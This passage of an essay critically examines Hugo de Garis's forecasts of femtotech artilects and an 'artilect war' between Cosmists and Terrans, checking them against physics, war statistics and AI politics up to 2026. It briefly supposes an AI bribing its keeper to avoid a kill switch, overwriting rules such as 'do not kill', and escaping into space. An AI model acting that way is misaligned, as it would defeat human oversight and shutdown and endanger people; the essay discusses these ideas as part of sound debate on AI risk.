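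In an earlier essay, de Garis had surveyed other phenomena that might serve as a basis for femtotech. The companion article, *There's Plenty More Room at the Bottom* (Goertzel, 2011), mentions two of them, microscopic black holes and condensates of squarks. Squarks are hypothetical partners of quarks that no experiment has found. A black hole with a radius of one femtometre would weigh about 670 million tonnes.

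### Strings of nuclear matter

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had worked with de Garis on the China-Brain Project, preferred to start from whole protons and neutrons. He took up a proposal by Alexander Bolonkin, an engineer in Brooklyn, for a material that Bolonkin named AB-Matter after himself, and discussed it with the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Bolonkin's *Femtotechnology* (2010), published in the Journal of Aerospace Engineering, describes uses for the material, including vehicles that pass through walls.

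Many readers objected that Bolonkin's material would fall apart, as large nuclei do. In *Femtotechnology: AB-Needles*, Bolonkin (2010) replied that this applies to round lumps, while he would arrange the particles in single file. He argued that the protons in the string repel each other and so keep it taut, much as air pressure keeps a long balloon straight. He calculated that two neighbouring protons push each other apart with 75 newtons, and that a whole string of protons pushes on the one at its end with 123 newtons. The nuclear force can hold up to 600 newtons, so he concluded that the string would survive at any length.

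But 123 newtons is the force on only the last proton. In the middle of the string, every proton on one side repels every proton on the other, and the total force grows with the logarithm of the length. For a one-metre string of protons, it is about 2,600 newtons, more than four times Bolonkin's maximum. By his own numbers, the string would snap at about 2,500 protons, a length of four trillionths of a metre. He also proposed spacing the protons out with neutrons and surrounding the string with electrons. Both would reduce the repulsion, but he relies on the repulsion to keep the string straight.

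The string would not stay straight anyway, because nuclear matter behaves like a liquid with very strong surface tension. Particles in a nucleus release energy by touching as many neighbours as possible, so they gather into a ball. A proton and a neutron bind with an energy of 2.2 million electronvolts. If each of the three links in a proton-neutron-proton-neutron string had that binding energy, the total would be 6.6 million. The same four particles in a ball make a helium nucleus, which has a binding energy of 28.3 million (Bolonkin gives 4 million). The electrical repulsion between two protons at this distance is less than 1 million, far too little to stop the string from curling into droplets. A string of protons alone would not hold together even at the start, because two protons do not bind to each other.

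Bolonkin's "law of stability" does not account for this problem. It allows up to about 240 protons and neutrons within three femtometres of any point, but a sphere of that size holds only about 18 at nuclear density, so the limit is too high to rule anything out.

Neutron decay is a lesser problem. A free neutron lasts about 15 minutes on average before it turns into a proton, releasing about 0.8 million electronvolts. A neutron cannot decay if doing so would break bonds with a binding energy greater than that, which is why deuterium, one proton bound to one neutron, is stable. An alternating string might also avoid decay if it could overcome the other problems. Rods and sheets of nuclear matter probably exist inside neutron stars, but there the weight of the star holds them in shape.

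Goertzel admitted that stability was a serious issue and that nobody knew whether such matter could exist without a star's gravity. He still thought the subject worth studying, partly to nudge physicists towards useful questions. He also imagined that an AI only slightly better than people at physics might find a stable design, and that a far more powerful AI could then run on the resulting computers. His view is too generous to Bolonkin's strings, which conflict with ordinary nuclear data. Nobody has found a strangelet, a hypothetical lump that contains strange quarks as well as the usual kinds, but Goertzel had a better case there because respected theories disagree about whether large ones would be stable.

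### What physicists can do with nuclei

Since 2024 physicists have used lasers to switch nuclei of thorium-229 between their two lowest energy states, and in 2025 and 2026 they were developing clocks based on this. The switch takes only 8.4 electronvolts, while most nuclei need thousands or millions. In a crystal the excited state lasts about ten minutes, long enough to store a bit. But the laser's wavelength is ten million times the width of the nucleus, so the beam excites many nuclei at once. Each nucleus also sits inside an atom of normal size, so this method would store bits no more densely than one per atom.

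Methods for rearranging nuclei are even cruder. In 2025 a team at CERN reported that near-collisions between lead nuclei had produced 86 billion gold nuclei over several years by knocking out three protons at a time. The gold weighed 29 trillionths of a gram in total.

### Civilisations inside particles

De Garis also used femtotech to answer a question from the physicist Enrico Fermi. If other civilisations have had billions of years to spread through the galaxy, where are they? De Garis reasoned that artilects built at the nanometre scale could not compete with faster ones built at the femtometre scale, so they would keep rebuilding themselves smaller, and the oldest civilisations might now fit inside a proton. He had the idea around the turn of the century. "I chuckled, but now I take it very seriously," he wrote in an essay quoted in Daily Grail's *Are Super-Intelligent Aliens Hiding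 Within Our Atoms?* He called the search for radio signals provincial, but rather than cancel it, he proposed adding a Search for Infra Particle Intelligence.

De Garis asked why all particles of one type are exact copies of each other, and suggested this might be a clue that they contain civilisations. It is evidence against that idea. Two protons cannot occupy the same quantum state, but this rule applies only because protons are indistinguishable. If they contained civilisations with different histories, they would differ, and more of them could occupy the lowest energy levels of a nucleus than physicists observe. The only thing that can vary in a proton at rest is the direction of its spin, which can store one bit.

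Centauri Dreams presented the proposal in 2014 as a solution wild enough to liven up many future discussions. Some readers welcomed it for getting people to think beyond radio signals. Others called it untestable, or asked whether a single cosmic ray could wipe out a civilisation of that size. Centauri Dreams also reported a more modest argument by the physicist Frank Wilczek, which doesn't require femtotech. He argues that fast minds that need up-to-date information from each other have to stay close together to avoid signal delays, so an advanced civilisation might keep its technology small and inconspicuous. One reader objected to de Garis's proposal that some civilisations would presumably not have shrunk yet, and astronomers should still be able to see those. The same objection applies to Wilczek's argument.

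## Cosmists, Terrans and the predicted war

De Garis expects the question of whether to build artilects to divide people this century, as the ownership of capital did in the last. In the 2001 manuscript, he admits that he chose the camps' names to favour the Cosmists, but he argues the Terran case at length and finds it very powerful.

### The Cosmists

Cosmists point out that people live about 80 years in a universe billions of years old, on a planet orbiting one of some 200 billion stars in the galaxy. They argue that an artilect could live forever, explore the universe and understand things that people never will. Building one would also meet a religious need. De Garis regards traditional religions as superstition but feels the impulse behind them, and he offers Cosmism as a "scientist's religion" whose gods people could build.

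His best argument is a thought experiment in which an extraterrestrial visits the Earth three billion years ago and alters the DNA of every bacterium so that nothing larger can ever evolve. There would be no plants, no animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. Most people feel that this would be a loss, even though the larger creatures that did evolve ate bacteria in enormous numbers. De Garis says people are too stupid to know what the artilects' equivalent of the Ninth would be.

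The story shows that people can value more than the survival of one species, but it gives much less support for risking extinction. Bacteria have no plans or fears, and they survived the rise of larger creatures. The extraterrestrial's change is also permanent, whereas people who decide against artilects in 2080 can change their minds in 2180.

De Garis expects committed Cosmists to value one artilect above a trillion trillion people, and their leaders to accept a billion deaths to build one. He says he is not that kind of Cosmist. He doesn't derive the trillion trillion figure, but it matches the ratio of his hand-held machine's switching rate to a brain's. If value depended on bit flips, a current AI chip would already be worth about a thousand people. It performs around 10^15 operations a second, and at 10,000 bit flips per operation that is 10^19 flips a second, compared with 10^16 for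 a brain.

The claim would be stronger if it counted happiness. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", which gets so much more happiness out of everything than people do that a strict utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. An artilect as happy as 10^24 people would be such a monster. But de Garis gives no reason to think that happiness increases with speed, and many people would reject the sacrifice even if it did.

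Someone who accepts the number still has no reason to hurry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general point in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If artilects could flourish for a billion years, waiting a century would lose a ten-millionth of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of a good outcome by more than one in ten million. The Cosmists' long view is therefore a good argument for patience, and Cosmists who were willing to wait would have little reason to fight.

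### The Terrans

The Terrans oppose artilects on grounds of self-defence. They argue that artilects might kill people, either deliberately or with the indifference of people swatting mosquitoes, and that the only way to eliminate that risk is never to build them.

De Garis's engineering method supports this fear, because a genetic algorithm works even if nobody understands the circuits it produces. He calls this "complexity independence" and thinks nobody could build a brain with a quadrillion connections any other way. Nobody could then tell from an artilect's structure how it would treat people. Testing it in the factory would be dangerous, because it might become far more intelligent during the test.

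The Terrans also have a strong argument about consent, since Cosmists would be risking the lives of people who had refused to accept the risk. Moving the experiments into deep space would not remove the danger, because the artilects could come back.

The demand for zero risk is harder to defend if enforcing it means war. De Garis's Terrans reason that killing a few million Cosmists would save billions of people, but he expects the war to kill billions. Suppose the war would kill half of humanity, while artilects would kill everyone with probability p. Counting only people alive at the time, the war saves lives on average only if p is above one half. If future generations also count, a much lower p could justify the war, provided the survivors could recover. De Garis's Terrans say that nobody can estimate p, so they cannot know whether the war is better than the danger it prevents.

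### The Cyborgs

Some Cyborgs hope to prevent the war by having everyone become an artilect, so that no Terrans remain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly expects people to merge with their technology, according to 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012). He took the optimistic side against de Garis in the BBC programme *Human V2.0*. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, took a small step towards becoming a cyborg in 2002, when surgeons connected 100 electrodes to a nerve in his arm.

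De Garis replies that this could prevent a war only if everyone changed at the same rate. He also argues that even a tiny implant would leave very little of the person. A grain of sugar storing one bit on each atom would have trillions of times the brain's capacity. If a mother added such a grain to her baby's brain, the child would use only about a trillionth of its capacity for human thoughts, and de Garis says she would in effect have killed the child. Terrans could not see who had an implant, so they would become more suspicious of everyone.

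De Garis is right that people would not all change together. His argument about the grain of sugar is less convincing, because it depends on almost heatless atomic switching, which nobody knows how to achieve. Today's brain implants help paralysed people move a cursor or speak, but they don't make anyone more intelligent. If capacity increased slowly, mixed minds might exist for a long time. He conceded to a correspondent that the human and artificial parts could contribute comparable amounts during a transition.

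### From a dispute to a war

The argument for war has six steps.

1. Engineers will be able to build artilects this century.
2. The question of whether to build them will dominate world politics.
3. Opinion will split about evenly, and neither side will give way.
4. No compromise will satisfy both sides.
5. The Terrans will have to strike before artilects exist, and the Cosmists will arm themselves in advance.
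6. A major war late this century will kill billions of people.

If each of the six steps had a 90% chance, given the steps before it, the chance of all six happening would be only 53%. De Garis thought the war was almost certain. If that means a total chance of 95%, each step would need a chance of more than 99%.

Terrans could reasonably fear machines with far less than a trillion trillion times human capacity, so the doubts about asteroid-sized computers do not defeat the argument at the start. De Garis predicted the political debate too early. He expected a vigorous debate among intellectuals between 2000 and 2010. According to Danaylov, in 2012, when de Garis was advising on a Hollywood film about species dominance, he thought the issue would be mainstream by 2014. AI became prominent in the 2026 American midterm elections. But candidates talked mainly about jobs, electricity bills and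 children's use of chatbots, the law firm WilmerHale wrote in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*.

### Votes and polls

De Garis often ended his lectures with a vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. He had expected about 10% to say yes. The vote usually split between 40/60 and 60/40, and he concluded that such an even division would make the war more bitter.

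He gives no dates, places or numbers of voters. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not typical of the public, and these audiences had just heard an enthusiast describe such machines. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The questions differ from de Garis's, and the institute has an interest in the answer, but the result is much closer to his original guess than to the votes at his lectures.

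The manuscript also contradicts the idea of an even split. De Garis expects most people to side with the Terrans once they feel threatened, and thinks every country will probably adopt Terran policies in time. A large majority can get its way by passing laws, without a civil war. A small group of determined Cosmists could still cause great harm, but that would not be a war between two halves of humanity.

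De Garis says he describes the camps in black and white for dramatic effect and that most people probably have some sympathy with both. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, reads the book as a religious apocalypse. This reading fits a story in which two sides fight a final war over the arrival of gods, and de Garis calls Cosmism a religion. It also suggests one reason de Garis leaves so little room for people in the middle, though it doesn't show that his forecast is false.

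### Friendly AI, bans and other compromises

An obvious compromise would be to build very intelligent machines that remain on humanity's side. The Singularity Institute worked on this under the name "friendly AI". In August 2012 de Garis attacked the idea in Humanity Plus Magazine, with five arguments that 33rd Square summarises:

- People cannot foresee the motives of a mind trillions of trillions of times above their own.
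- Artificial brains will be so complex that people can discover what they do only by running them, when it may be too late.
- Terran politicians will ban artilects whatever the researchers promise.
- Cosmic rays will alter molecule-sized circuits and could change a friendly machine's goals.
- Engineers will use genetic algorithms, which give unpredictable results.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, the institute's researchers Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) answer the argument about motives by discussing how a machine might be given humanity's goals before it improves itself beyond control. A machine that truly had those goals would have a reason to keep them, because changing them would lead to results it did not want. People would not need to predict its every thought. A chess player cannot predict a stronger program's moves but can predict that it will try to win. Muehlhauser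 and Helm admit, however, that human values are complex and hard to specify.

Simple rules may not be enough to make AI safe. Pavlacka (2012), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of the Human Race*, warns that a machine might overwrite a rule such as "do not kill" after updating itself several times, and that public fear of this could lead to an artilect war. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, also reject attempts to make AI safe merely by constraining its behaviour, and call for a science of safety engineering that would build systems around human values.

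Cosmic rays are a much smaller problem. A designer can store three copies of a goal and use the version that at least two copies share. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted, the chance that at least two are corrupted is about three in a trillion.

The complexity argument is the best of the five. Developers now rarely use genetic algorithms and instead train networks by making many small, calculated adjustments, but they still cannot fully explain the result. This shows that nobody can yet guarantee a friendly machine, but it leaves open whether anyone ever will.

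The argument about politicians implies that friendly AI would be useless even if it worked. 33rd Square calls this argument the weakest, because someone would build artilects despite a ban, just as someone would clone a human. But nobody has shown the world a cloned human in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep was born, so bans can hold for a long time.

De Garis also expects a ban, and in the manuscript the United Nations tries to limit machine intelligence after a serious incident. He thinks governments would have to become police states to enforce the limit, because Cosmists with nanotechnology could work in their basements. In 2026 the most capable models require huge data centres and chips that only a few companies can make. Inspectors could find those far more easily than a basement laboratory, although better algorithms may reduce the hardware needed. De Garis is more convincing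 on kill switches. He points out that a clever machine could bribe its keeper, perhaps with a cure for cancer, and that switching off a worldwide network might wreck the economy.

Another compromise would be for the two sides to live apart. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, compared de Garis with Hans Moravec, who also imagined advanced AI in space. Moravec expected a period of temporary stability in which the machines would leave the Earth alone while their abilities matured. De Garis instead expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists. He admitted that artilects might leave the solar system, but thought this unlikely because he expected billions of Terrans to eventually invent a missile fast enough to catch the fleeing colony.

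In 2012, Goertzel suggested another possibility, an "AI nanny" somewhat more intelligent than people. It would watch over humanity and delay anything smarter until people understood the risks. Many Terrans would distrust it, but de Garis has not shown that everyone would reject every such arrangement.

### Striking first

The Terrans think they have about an even chance against human Cosmists and none against advanced artilects, so waiting weakens their position and gives them a reason to strike first. The Cosmists can follow the same reasoning and prepare.

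De Garis describes two different wars. In the manuscript, several hundred Cosmists, disguised as a mining company or a religious order, settle on an asteroid. They develop a secret weapon, perhaps a plague of tiny machines, and reveal it when the Terrans find them. In the 2008 paper, the Terrans seize a world government in a coup and begin to exterminate the Cosmists and Cyborgs, who are ready to fight back.

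In both accounts, war requires enough time for the camps to form and arm. De Garis defines "climbing time" as the period between the first signs of machine intelligence and its explosive growth. If it is shorter than about five years, he expects no artilect war, though people might still fight the artilects. He thought ten years would be enough for a war and expected the period to begin no earlier than 2030. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a plausible starting point. Four years later, there is a public debate but there are no armed camps.

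His favourite historical comparison, the conflict between capitalist and communist states, also weakens his case. The two sides disagreed bitterly about who should own capital, and each feared that the other would gain a decisive advantage. They fought terrible wars through allies, but the United States and the Soviet Union never fought the all-out war that both had prepared for. De Garis compares the asteroid standoff to this balance of terror without explaining why deterrence would fail the second time.

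The fear of waiting too long is still reasonable, and others have reached similar conclusions. Yudkowsky, who once hoped to build friendly AI, wrote in Time in March 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a ban. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt at AI dominance. These proposals concern states and computers, not the extermination of people for their beliefs. They also fit de Garis's prediction of a military AI race between the United States and China better than his prediction of a war of ideologies.

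### The gigadeath curve

De Garis gets his figure of "billions" of deaths by extending a graph of three past wars. He gives 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second.

If the Second World War killed 75 million people, the death toll grew 75-fold in the 130 years after 1815. At that rate, a war in 2090 would kill about 9 billion people, or nearly everyone. But many estimates put the Napoleonic Wars at several million deaths, and starting from 5 million reduces the forecast to 1.5 billion. Using only the two world wars raises it to about 90 billion, far more people than will be alive.

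The choice of wars also matters. China's Taiping Rebellion, which ended in 1864, killed 20 million people or more, so the record death toll stayed roughly flat from then until 1918. No war since 1945 has killed anywhere near as many people as the Second World War.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied all 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). He found no clear evidence that large wars were becoming more or less common. Among the larger wars, those with ten times as many battle deaths were about 3.4 times rarer. If that pattern continues, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years, which gives about a 4% chance of one before 2100. Including civilian deaths might double that chance. The estimate is very uncertain, because a billion is about 60 times the battle deaths of the Second World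 War, the largest war in the data.

De Garis could have made a better argument from existing nuclear weapons. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in Nature Food in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people, mainly because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other researchers dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, but gigadeath clearly does not require future weapons or a dispute about artilects.

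### The two camps in 2026

Some people now hold recognisably Cosmist views. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it. Goertzel also calls himself a Cosmist but uses the word differently. *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) draws on an older Russian movement and promotes joy, growth and choice. It does not require anyone to accept human extinction.

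The closest thing to a Terran programme is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. It has not become law. De Garis predicted that people would demand such a ban, but he expected it to come after machines had done serious harm.

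Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, fits neither camp well. On November 30, 2026, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement from the Prime Minister's Office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also wants countries to use AI for beneficial purposes. De Garis thought Terran leaders would reject this kind of controlled development as too risky.

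The leaders of AI companies are an even better test, because de Garis expected most of them to be powerful Cosmists. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A Cosmist would not say this sincerely. But de Garis also predicted that industry leaders would try to calm the public while continuing to build smarter machines, and OpenAI is still building them, so the company's actions when control conflicts with progress will be better evidence than the statement.

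De Garis expected sabotage and the assassination of company heads before the war. Wired reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after an alleged threat from a person who had been involved with an anti-AI group. In April 2026 an attacker threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, but nobody was hurt. These events resemble the early violence in his scenario, but they are the acts of individuals. No Terran movement has taken up arms, and most opponents of superintelligence are trying to stop it through legislation, lawsuits and peaceful protest.
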